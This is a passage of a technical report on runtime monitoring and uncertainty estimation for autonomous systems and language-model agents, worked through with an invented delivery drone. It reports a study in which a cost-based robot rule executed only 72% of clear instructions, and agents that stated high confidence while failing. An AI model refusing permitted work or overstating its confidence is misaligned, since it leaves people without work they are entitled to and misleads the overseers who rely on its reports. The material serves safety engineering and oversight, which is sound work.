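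A faster climb needs a larger margin. At 3 metres a second, the drone climbs 24 metres in the operator's 8 seconds alone, so the alert has to sound at 96 metres. A fixed altitude threshold must therefore be set for the fastest climb the designer expects, so the alert will sound earlier than necessary in slower ones. It will also stay on throughout a flight planned to cruise at 110 metres. An alert based on the time left to the boundary avoids both problems, since a drone in level flight is not approaching its ceiling. But a drone that cruises 2 metres below the ceiling has almost no time left if a gust lifts it, so designers may want a minimum distance as well.

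The same calculation works for any limit that a system approaches at a measurable rate, such as the pressure in a tank or the spending budget of a software agent. It also shows when an alert is pointless. If the drone can go from level flight to a breach in 4 seconds, no threshold will give enough time to an operator who needs 8 seconds to respond. The designer then has to slow the drone down near the limit, shrink the space it plans to use, or let software act instead.

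### Flicker, prediction and slow drift

Measurements fluctuate, so an alert with a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. If the threshold is 108 metres and successive readings are 107.9, 108.1, 107.8 and 108.2, the operator gets two alerts in four readings. Hysteresis prevents this by using separate thresholds for starting and ending an alert. The alert might start at 108 metres and end only when the drone is below 104.

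Another method is a dwell time, which requires the condition to last for a set period before the alert changes. A two-second dwell before the alert starts would filter out brief spikes, but the drone would climb another 3 metres in that time, so the threshold would have to drop to 105 metres to preserve the operator's 8 seconds. A dwell before the alert ends does not reduce the warning time, though the operator may briefly see an alert after the problem has passed.

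Time to the boundary is a simple prediction that assumes the drone will keep climbing at its current rate. If that rate is uncertain, the monitor can calculate a range. At 1 to 2 metres a second, the drone would climb the last 6 metres in 3 to 6 seconds, and a monitor designed to be cautious would use the 3-second figure. The monitor can also use the drone's plan. If the drone is due to level off at 112 metres, checking the plan can prevent the needless alert that a straight-line prediction would cause at 108 metres. If a faulty route includes a climb to 130 metres, the monitor can warn the operator before the climb begins. The monitor still has to check the actual path, however, because a drone with a failing motor will not follow its plan.

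Slow drift needs a different test, because no single reading looks alarming. The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test in 1954. It adds up small deviations in one direction and subtracts a fixed allowance each time, so ordinary noise does not accumulate. The sum resets to zero whenever it falls below zero.

Suppose the invented drone compares the altitudes from its air-pressure sensor and its satellite receiver. The gap between them should average zero. The designer sets an allowance of 0.5 metres and an alarm for any sum above 3 metres.

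| Reading | Gap (m) | Gap minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1, alarm |

An alarm set to trigger at a gap of 2 metres would never have gone off. Lowering the CUSUM threshold detects drift sooner, but chance runs of noise then cause more false alarms. Detecting drift in the other direction requires a second sum with the signs reversed. The CUSUM alarm does not show which of the two instruments is drifting.

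### Switching to a trusted backup

When an operator cannot respond in time, software has to keep the system within its envelope. But the most capable controllers, especially those with neural networks, are the hardest to prove safe. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to address this problem. It pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a small piece of decision logic switches to the simpler one when the system gets too close to a limit.

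The standard ASTM F3269 applies this idea, known as run-time assurance, to aircraft. Schirmer and colleagues describe its main parts as a complex function, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. The complex function may be a black box, but the monitor and recovery functions must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that engineers developed them with acceptable rigour. The standard also addresses coverage, which is whether the monitor and recovery functions together handle every critical task.

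The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose the invented drone's backup needs half a second to take control and can then reduce the climb rate by 1.5 metres per second every second. At a climb rate of 1.5 metres per second, the drone rises 0.75 metres before the backup takes control and another 0.75 metres before it stops climbing. The monitor must therefore switch by 118.5 metres. This is the same calculation as for the operator's alert, with a shorter response time, and it gives the drone a second threshold. The operator gets an alert at about 106 metres and can deal with the cause. At 114 metres it is too late for the operator to act, but the monitor can still switch at any point in the next 4.5 metres. If the climb continues, the backup levels the drone off just below the ceiling.

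A backup cannot compensate for a monitor that works from wrong data. If the altitude reading is 5 metres too low, the monitor will switch at a reading of 118.5 metres, when the drone is at 123.5 metres and has already left its envelope. The monitor therefore needs at least one source of information that does not share the main controller's faults. The backup's action can also be wrong for the situation. Hovering is a sensible response to an unexpected climb but a poor one when the battery is nearly empty. IMO expects ships to have more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment calls for it.

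Switching also adds a mode that the operator can miss, so the display should label this mode separately and show which limit triggered the switch and what would return control to the main system. Hysteresis is also useful because without it, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary.

### DLR's route from written limits to a running monitor

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has published a detailed example of how to build such monitors. Schirmer and colleagues sort the properties worth checking into five levels, from individual parts of the aircraft up to the permission under which it flies.

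| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One part | The lidar, a laser range sensor, produces a value every second |
| System | Several related parts | Acceleration over the last second matches the change in velocity |
| Aircraft | Several systems together | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | Whether the task is on course | The aircraft reaches waypoints A, B and G in that order |
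| Operation | Limits on the whole operation | The aircraft makes a safe landing within 30 seconds if an emergency helicopter enters the airspace |

Comparing alerts across levels can help an operator find the source of a problem. If the invented drone misses a waypoint, the mission-level alert shows only that the delivery is off course. A simultaneous item-level alert from the satellite receiver would suggest that the drone's position estimate is unreliable and that sending it to another waypoint would not help. One failed part can set off alerts on several levels, so a display should group them instead of listing them as separate faults.

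Torens and colleagues show how to turn a written ODD into a monitor. In DLR's flight tests, a drone stood in for an air taxi approaching a landing spot, and an onboard model processed camera images to detect people on the ground. The ODD limited the model to the conditions in which the team had recorded its training images: altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres a second, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. People would appear too small in the images for the model from higher up and too large from lower down.

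An engineer first enters the ranges in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A program then translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. For each boundary it writes a trigger, which is a condition and a message, such as:

trigger alt > 230.0 "alt upper bound exceeded"

The limit in this trigger is 230 metres, although the ODD's upper limit is 50, because the ODD gives altitude above the ground and the drone's log records it above sea level, in millimetres. Someone has to convert the units and add the height of the ground, which is about 180 metres at the test site, judging by the generated limits. At an airfield 150 metres above sea level, the same trigger would accept a drone 80 metres above the ground. Torens and colleagues suggest measuring altitude relative to the first log entry, which would prevent this error as long as the log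 starts on the ground. Someone also has to match each name in the ODD to the right column in the log by hand.

The file also contains warning bounds at 25 and 45 metres, 5 metres inside the limits. The operator of the invented drone needs 8 seconds' warning, which these bounds would give only if the DLR drone climbed or descended no faster than about 0.6 metres a second. An automatic switch would need a much smaller margin.

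Torens and colleagues ran the monitor on logs from the drone flights, where it detected an altitude violation, and on simulated airliner flights in which they deliberately steered the aircraft out of its ODD. These tests show that the translation works, but the researchers did not measure how often the monitor misses departures from the ODD or raises false alarms.

RTLola can express more than fixed limits. One of Schirmer and colleagues' rules compares the average altitude over one second with the average over the previous second and triggers if they differ by more than 5 metres. Another starts a timer for every new waypoint and triggers if the aircraft does not arrive in time. The program that translates RTLola can calculate in advance how much memory many monitors will need, which matters on a small flight computer. It cannot do so for the waypoint rule because the number of waypoints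 is not known beforehand.

Schirmer and colleagues argue that such languages are less error-prone than ordinary code. They write a rule both ways, requiring that after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three successive readings within a second. The RTLola version takes six lines, compared with 41 for the handwritten code. The handwritten code also contains a mistake, which supports their argument. It overwrites its record of success at every new reading, so it wrongly prints "Violation" if an aircraft climbs promptly and then levels off before the second is up.

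They also list drawbacks: no single language covers every kind of rule, most of the tools are academic, and engineers seldom learn these languages in training. Some rules are impossible to monitor in any language. For example, no finite recording can settle whether a drone will always eventually return to base, because it might still return later or fail to return next time. Adding a deadline, such as 30 minutes, makes the rule checkable.

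### Conditions that nobody can sense or list in advance

The main objection to this approach is that a monitor can check only what engineers thought of and what sensors can measure. Engineers can easily write "no cobblestones" into a car's ODD, but Torens and colleagues note that a sensor may struggle to tell cobblestones from concrete. The same goes for "cloudy" or "urban". A monitor might report that the system is within its envelope because the condition that matters is not among its inputs.

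Engineers can sometimes define a vague condition in measurable terms. Torens and colleagues cite a language for writing ODDs that defines light rain as droplets below a certain size and a rainfall rate below 2. Data on other conditions can come from outside sources, such as a weather service. Torens and colleagues conclude that if neither method works, or if the sensor fails, the machine-learning component cannot safely operate, because nobody can establish whether it is within its ODD. A monitor should therefore be able to report "unknown" as well as "inside" and "outside". When a wind reading is missing, displaying "wind: unknown" gives the operator a reason to be careful, while defaulting to green would falsely reassure them.

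Operators can also avoid some conditions the system cannot measure by restricting where and when it runs. For example, a drone that cannot recognise crowds can be limited to farmland, where a crowd is unlikely. A monitor then checks the drone's position against a boundary on a map, which is easier than detecting crowds. SORA applies the same reasoning to unreliable aircraft.

Conditions that nobody thought to list are harder to deal with. In *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, Saxena, Grundt and colleagues propose a catalogue of known traffic situations instead of a list of dangerous ones. Each entry describes a general pattern, such as a car alone in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. A monitor compares the current situation with every entry and, if none matches, treats the situation as novel and records the sensor data. Experts study the recordings and add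 new entries. The catalogue starts empty, so every situation is novel at first. They demonstrated the method in a driving simulator with three entries.

They designed it to save storage, since a car's sensors can produce about 5 gigabytes a second. But an operator could receive the same signal as a warning. The warning would miss anything the description of a situation leaves out. Their example describes only lanes and cars, so a mattress on the road could not make a situation novel. Matching an entry also shows only that experts have seen that kind of situation before.

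Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operation instead of asking experts to write it. Their method treats each recorded condition as a point and gives it a zone of influence that fades with distance. The score for a new condition combines the influence of all the recorded points:

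score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the influences of the individual points, each between 0 and 1. If two points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method uses held-out recordings to set a threshold that excludes no more than a chosen share, such as 10%, of similar future conditions. Because the score falls gradually, designers could also set warning zones that alert the operator before the system crosses the boundary.

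A derived ODD can capture combinations of conditions that separate ranges miss. For example, an aircraft may be able to fly safely when it is fast or low, but not both at once. The smallest convex shape around the recorded points can have the same problem as separate ranges, because it also encloses any gaps between the points. Christensen and colleagues tested this on data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system by removing one region of conditions from the recordings. The convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. Their method accepted 4%, or less than 1% when given examples of excluded conditions.

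This caution makes the method reject many valid conditions. In tests on the vertical and horizontal parts of the system, more than 99% of the conditions it accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of familiar conditions, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. Half of the test points came from across the full permitted ranges, including areas that the recordings rarely reached, so an operator would probably see fewer false alerts on ordinary flights than these figures suggest.

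Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert judgement, not replace it, because it identifies where data are plentiful rather than where operation is safe. The derived ODD would include a dangerous approach that pilots had routinely flown without an accident, and a harmless approach that nobody had recorded would trigger an alert.

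## Measuring a model's uncertainty and reporting it

Even when a monitor confirms that a drone is within its operating envelope, the drone's camera model may misjudge the ground below. Operators therefore also need to know how likely each judgement is to be wrong. Software can estimate this in several ways, but operators should check the estimates against a record of the model's right and wrong answers before treating them as probabilities.

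### Noise and missing knowledge

Suppose a delivery drone's camera model gives a 50% probability that the ground is clear. If fog has blurred the picture, the uncertainty comes from noise in the input, and better training would not reduce it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the picture is sharp but shows artificial turf, which never appeared in the training pictures, the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and training the model on pictures of artificial turf could reduce it.

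In fog, the operator can have the drone wait and take another picture. Over artificial turf, more pictures would not help, so the operator should look at the picture and decide, or send the drone home. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for software agents. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but if it is missing a fact, it should look it up or hand over the decision.

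The 50% figure alone does not show which kind of uncertainty the operator is facing, but several models judging the same picture can. Uncertainty here is measurable as entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two. It splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

| Picture | Four models' probabilities of "clear" | Total | Average of individual models | Disagreement |
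|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn in fog | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Artificial turf | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Both rows average 50%, but in fog every model's prediction is uncertain, while over the turf the models make confident predictions that contradict each other. Lin and colleagues point out that this calculation fails for a single language model, because there are no other models to compare it with. The formula then attributes all the model's uncertainty to noise, even where the cause is a lack of knowledge.

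### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

The model's own output score is the uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation. A classifier calculates a raw score for each possible answer, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 3.0 for "clear" and 0.8 for "blocked" become 20.1 and 2.2, so the probability of "clear" is 20.1 ÷ 22.3 = 0.90. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the possible answers. When the drone hovers over something new to the model, such as a pool cover, the model still has to divide the total between "clear" and "blocked", and may give nearly all of it to one of them. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) warn in *ENCP*, a study of robots that follow written directions through buildings, that neural networks can be overconfident.

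An ensemble is a group of models that do the same job. Engineers might train five networks on the same pictures, each from different random starting values, and have all five judge every new picture. The average of their probabilities is the confidence, and their spread measures disagreement. The networks tend to agree on pictures like those in the training data and can differ more on others. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a burden on a small drone. All five can also make the same mistake if the training pictures have a gap or wrong labels.

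Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that they keep it on. The software runs the same picture through the network perhaps 20 times, with different units off each time, and calculates the average and spread of the answers. Compared with an ensemble, this saves memory but not time, and the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses.

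Distance from the training data is a more direct test of whether an input is out of distribution. A network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before classifying it. Engineers record the features of the training pictures and measure how far a new picture's features lie from them. If training pictures of lawns lie 4 units from their common centre on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a picture 9 units from that centre is five standard deviations beyond the average. A large distance does not prove that the model is wrong, and the distance can be small for an object unlike those in the training pictures, such as a pale tarpaulin that the network's features barely distinguish from a patio.

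### Checking the score against the record

Suppose the drone company checks 1,000 landing judgements that the model made at 0.90 confidence and finds that 780 (78%) were correct. The score overstates the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. An operator who trusted the score would expect 100 mistakes and get 220. With 1,000 judgements, the standard error of the 78% is only about 1.3 points, so chance does not explain the gap. With 20 judgements, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence that the score is too high.

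Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this check to all levels of confidence. Engineers group the judgements into bins by confidence, find the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgements in its bin.

| Confidence | Judgements | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 64% | 4 points |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 78% | 12 points |
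| 0.97 | 1,500 | 96% | 1 point |

The ECE is (500 × 4 + 1,000 × 12 + 1,500 × 1) ÷ 3,000, or about 5 points. If the drone descends by itself at 0.90, the 12-point gap matters more than this average. The ECE also depends on how engineers choose the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method appears best.

A score can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. If 80% of landing spots are clear, a program that always reports 0.80 has an ECE of zero but gives a lawn and a pond the same score. Engineers therefore also measure ranking, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

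The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Dividing the drone's 3.0 and 0.8 by 1.74 lowers its confidence from 0.90 to 0.78, in line with the record. With two possible answers, using the same constant for every picture leaves the pictures in the same order of confidence. The correction may also fail in new conditions. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites research in which corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

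### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction leaves the score as it is and returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The model does not need to be calibrated. For the invented drone with a 10% error target, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 99 landing-spot pictures that played no part in training, and have people label each one "clear", "person" or "water".
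2. For each picture, subtract the model's probability for the right label from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of cases, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest result. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new picture, keep every label that scores 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

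If the model gives "clear" 0.93, "person" 0.04 and "water" 0.03, the set contains only "clear". If it gives 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, the set contains "clear" and "water".

If the new picture comes from the same conditions as the other 99, the method guarantees that the set contains the right label with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. The new picture's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it is no higher than the threshold, and the set contains the right label.

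This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that rearranging the 100 cases would not change their joint probability. It also guarantees the target rate only on average. If 90% of deliveries are to lawns and the rest are to gardens with ponds, the sets could be right 94% of the time on lawns and 54% of the time near ponds and still meet the target.

The guarantee is also weaker for a drone that acts only when the set contains one label. Suppose 1,000 pictures give 700 sets with one label and 300 with all three. A set with every label cannot miss, so if 100 sets miss the right label, all of them are among the 700. The error rate is then 10% overall but 14% when the drone acts. Stricter targets need more data. With 99 cases and a target of 0.5%, k rounds up to 100, more than the number of cases, so every set has to contain every label. That target needs at least 199 cases.

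When conditions change, new scores no longer rank evenly among the old ones. If the company calibrates the drone in summer and it then snows, high scores may become more common, in which case more sets would miss the right label and the output would not show it. Feliren and colleagues tested their version of the method on 300 random splits of routes within the same pool, and average coverage stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Coverage was lower in buildings that had not contributed calibration routes.

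Steps within one task also break the exchangeability assumption, because each move affects what the robot sees next. Feliren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole routes, scoring each one by its worst step. The guarantee then covers all the steps of a new route together, provided the routes are exchangeable. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies the same idea to alarms, setting the alarm threshold from the highest failure score in each of a robot's successful runs. This limits the chance of flagging a successful run, but not the chance of missing a failure.

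Adaptive variants try to cope with changing conditions. Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, but engineers need to know how much more common each kind of case has become. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that adjusts the working error level after every answer:

new level = old level + step size × (target − miss)

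Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level from 0.100 to 0.091, which makes later sets larger. A hit raises it to 0.101. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits, and over a long period the miss rate settles near 10% even if conditions change. The method requires the right answer after each judgement, which is not always available. For example, landing a drone shows whether the ground was clear, but if the drone flies home instead, the answer usually remains unknown.

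### Robots that ask for help

A robot can use a set of possible answers to decide when to ask for help. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, does this for robots that plan with a language model. The model scores several possible next actions, and conformal prediction uses the scores to choose a set of them. The robot carries out the action if the set contains only one, and asks a person to choose if it contains more.

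However, a stricter target produces larger sets and more requests. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) reduced the number of requests by penalising the model during training when the set contained another action alongside the right one. They tested a small model on missions in a simulated grid, such as picking up a key, with six possible actions at each step and a person available to answer requests.

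| Training and target | Steps with a request for help | Missions with no request | Missions planned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 95% | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| Conformal, 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| Conformal, 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |

Relaxing the target from 95% to 85% cut the remaining requests by about 90% and lowered the share of correct plans by less than 2 percentage points. In this test, the choice of target affected the operator's workload much more than the new training did. In 80 missions with different objects and a different layout, Wang and colleagues found that 98.1% of plans were correct at the 95% target. These missions may have been easier, though, because the grid was smaller.

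Feliren and colleagues let the operator decide how large the set of possible actions must be before the robot asks for help. A higher limit means fewer requests, but the robot must more often choose between several actions by itself. In their test, a simulated helper always supplied the correct action. Real helpers make mistakes and may have a whole fleet to look after, so their help would be less reliable.

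KnowNo's rule does not take into account how much harm a wrong action would do. Derner adds this by giving every combination of action and situation a cost:

| Action | Instruction is clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The software multiplies each cost by the probability of its situation and picks the action with the lowest total. If an instruction is 93% likely to be clear and 7% likely to be unsafe, executing it costs 0.07 × 20 = 1.40 and asking costs 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2 = 1.07, so the robot asks. At 96% and 4%, executing costs 0.80 and asking costs 1.04, so the robot executes. The two costs are equal when the probability that the instruction is clear is 18/19, or about 94.7%. An operator who thinks unsafe actions are worse can raise the 20 without retraining anything.

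Derner fitted the probabilities on household instructions and then tested them unchanged on other kinds of robot. The tests used written instructions and three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. None of the six configurations executed any of the 142 unsafe instructions, even after a scripted user insisted. But on household tasks, the robot executed only 72% of clear instructions, compared with 92% when Derner simply asked the model what to do. With that simple prompt, the robot executed only one unsafe instruction across all six configurations, so the safety advantage is small in this test. Outside the household, a conformal rule in the style of KnowNo did about as well as the cost-based method.

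### How confident is a language-model agent?

Many commercial language models do not give users the probabilities of the words they generate. An operator who wants a confidence figure then has to ask the model for one, or sample several answers and check whether they agree.

Agreement between samples has to be judged by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Lin and colleagues note that this is harder for actions, because whether two commands are equivalent depends on their consequences. Agreement also tends to be all or nothing. In Derner's study, ten samples were unanimous on between 74% and 98% of instructions, depending on the model, so agreement seldom distinguished easy cases from slightly doubtful ones.

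A rule based only on votes depends on how much probability it assigns to situations that received no votes. Derner adds a small constant v to the votes for each of the four situations. If all ten votes are for "clear", its probability is (10 + v) ÷ (10 + 4v). With v = 0.10, this is 97%, and the robot executes the instruction. With v = 0.56, it is 86%, and the robot asks. For two of the six configurations, the fitted constant was so high that the vote-only rule never executed a clear instruction. Adding the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this.

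Models' stated confidence has performed poorly in tests of longer tasks. Lin and colleagues had two small open-weight models do simulated household chores of up to 50 steps and state at each step how likely they were to complete the chore.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Stated minus actual success rate, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Stated minus actual success rate, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
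| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of a forecast from the step number alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Successful runs usually ended early, so most runs that reached step 41 were failing. The models' stated confidence did not reflect this, and an operator would have learned more from the step count. Llama's stated confidence was worse than chance because it tended to be higher in failing runs than in successful ones. Recalibration reduced its calibration error to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same low probability, which was useless for picking out the failures.

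More capable models are not necessarily better calibrated. On 300 questions that required searching for information, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for an older 32-billion-parameter model, but Gemini's calibration error was higher, at 25 points compared with 13. These runs lasted only about three steps, so they do not show how a frontier model's confidence would change over 50 steps.

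In the household runs, stated confidence also gave little warning of mistakes. On average, the first mistake came 35% of the way through the run for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in the action at that step. The agents later undid the damage in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in no more than 10%, largely because the recovery had used up their steps.

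### Why reliability does not simply multiply

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If every step has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, and no mistake can be undone, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

The steps of a real task are seldom independent, so multiplying their individual success rates can give the wrong success rate for the task. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying their rates gives 25%, but if the same coin toss decides both steps, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and if one step needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. The correct calculation multiplies together each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

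In Qwen's household runs, Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the individual steps predicted that 49% of runs would reach step 20 without an error, but 62% did. By step 50, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Multiplication underestimated the share of error-free runs because errors clustered in the same runs.

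Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each answer can greatly overestimate the chance that a whole chain of answers is correct. On chains of four unrelated questions, calibration errors of 16 to 20 points per question grew to between 36 and 53 points for the whole chain. In the cases where Lin and colleagues separated the causes, overconfidence about individual questions accounted for most of the error.

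Uncertainty can also get lost between steps. *LProp* (2026) describes how later steps treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise when an agent passes it on without its uncertainty. Passing on a confidence score helps, but it does not show which alternatives the agent considered. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from signals across the whole run. This estimate can help an operator decide whether to accept the finished work, but it comes too late to stop a harmful action during the run.

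### From component confidence to mission confidence

An operator is responsible for a whole mission, which depends on many components. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a way to combine confidence in the components. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Before the mission, engineers prove that the vehicle will behave safely if certain assumptions hold, for example that it responds to commands as the model predicts and that the error in its distance readings stays within a set limit. During the mission, a monitor estimates the probability that each assumption still holds.

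Engineers then write a logical formula that specifies when each assumption matters. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the distance reading must be accurate and the detection must not be a false alarm. If it has detected none, the distance reading is irrelevant, but the vehicle must not have missed an obstacle. (The printed formula swaps the false-alarm and missed-obstacle assumptions, but the explanation beside it is clear.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the overall confidence from being needlessly low.

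The result is a lower bound on the chance that the mission is on track, because a broken assumption does not always cause harm. For example, a strong current may push the vehicle off its predicted path with nothing nearby to hit.

Ruchkin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the probabilities, since one murky sonar image can cause both a false alarm and a wrong distance. Suppose the invented drone needs its landing judgement, position and wind reading to be right, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97. If the errors are independent, all three are right 90.3% of the time. If engineers don't know how the errors are related, they can still put the probability between 1 − (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 90% and 95%, the probability of the weakest component. The range widens with more components. For ten components at 95% each, it is 50% to 95%, so a useful figure requires data on which errors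 occur together. Ruchkin and colleagues planned to learn this from training data and simulations, but their paper is a proposal and reports no test.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) includes the surroundings in the uncertainty calculation. Its example is a self-parking car that must avoid pedestrians. The paper traces each hazard to conditions such as fog, poor light or speed, and links these to the object detector's reliability in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a table of probabilities for each link. The network uses current conditions from the car's sensors to calculate the detector's expected reliability and the uncertainty of that estimate.

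Suppose the invented drone's landing judgement is right 98% of the time in clear air and 80% of the time in thick fog, and the sensors indicate a 70% chance of thick fog. The combined reliability is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 85%. The display can also show fog as the reason for the lower figure, because it would return to 98% if the fog lifted.

### What a usable signal contains

An operator who sees "Confidence 0.90" still has to work out what might go wrong, how soon, and what to do about it. A usable signal includes this information. For the invented drone, it might contain the following.

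| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The drone lands on ground that is not clear |
| Time horizon | Within 20 seconds, if the descent goes ahead |
| Probability | 22% |
| Reason | Surface unlike the training pictures |
| Action | Look at the picture, then approve the landing or send the drone home |

The model was wrong in 220 of its 1,000 past judgements at 0.90 confidence, so the probability of error is 22%. Engineers have to check this probability for the exact event and time horizon on the display, because a 2% chance of motor failure during a flight is very different from a 2% chance in the next minute. If the model was wrong more often on unfamiliar surfaces than in its other judgements at 0.90, the display should use the error rate for those surfaces instead. The reason for the uncertainty also matters, because waiting can help in fog but not on an unfamiliar surface.

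The decision to intervene should depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected outcome of intervening with that of letting the system continue. For example, two agents may be equally likely to make a mistake, but sending an email to the wrong person is harder to reverse than opening the wrong file.

Suppose landing on an obstruction costs the drone company 50 units, flying home costs 10 and having the operator check the picture costs 1. At a 22% risk of an obstruction, descending without a check has an expected cost of 0.22 × 50 = 11. If the operator can always recognise an obstruction, checking has an expected cost of 1 + 0.22 × 10 = 3.2, so the signal should prompt the operator to check. At a 1% risk, descending has an expected cost of 0.5 and checking 1.1, so the drone should land without alerting the operator. If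 the risk is 22% but the battery won't last until the operator can respond, flying home at a cost of 10 is slightly better than descending at 11.

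## Tests of monitors on recorded and simulated data

An operator has to spend time on every alert, so a monitor is useful only if enough of its alerts are real and come early enough. Researchers measure this by running monitors on recorded or simulated cases with known answers and counting the faults each monitor catches, the faults it misses and the correct output it rejects. Many recent monitors catch a good share of the faults in these tests, but several also reject so much correct output that an operator could not rely on them.

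### What a monitor looks for

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three kinds according to what they detect:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is within its written operating conditions, often using sensors that the model itself does not use.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, before the model processes it.
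- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model is getting the answer wrong, in its internal values or its output.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates three kinds of failure with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data contains too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data because of the settings its engineers chose.

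Other researchers use these names differently, so results published under the same name may measure different things. Many published "OOD detectors" read the model's internal values, so Dario and colleagues class them as OMS monitors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of model scope if it doesn't activate the internal features that the model normally relies on, even if the model's answer is right.

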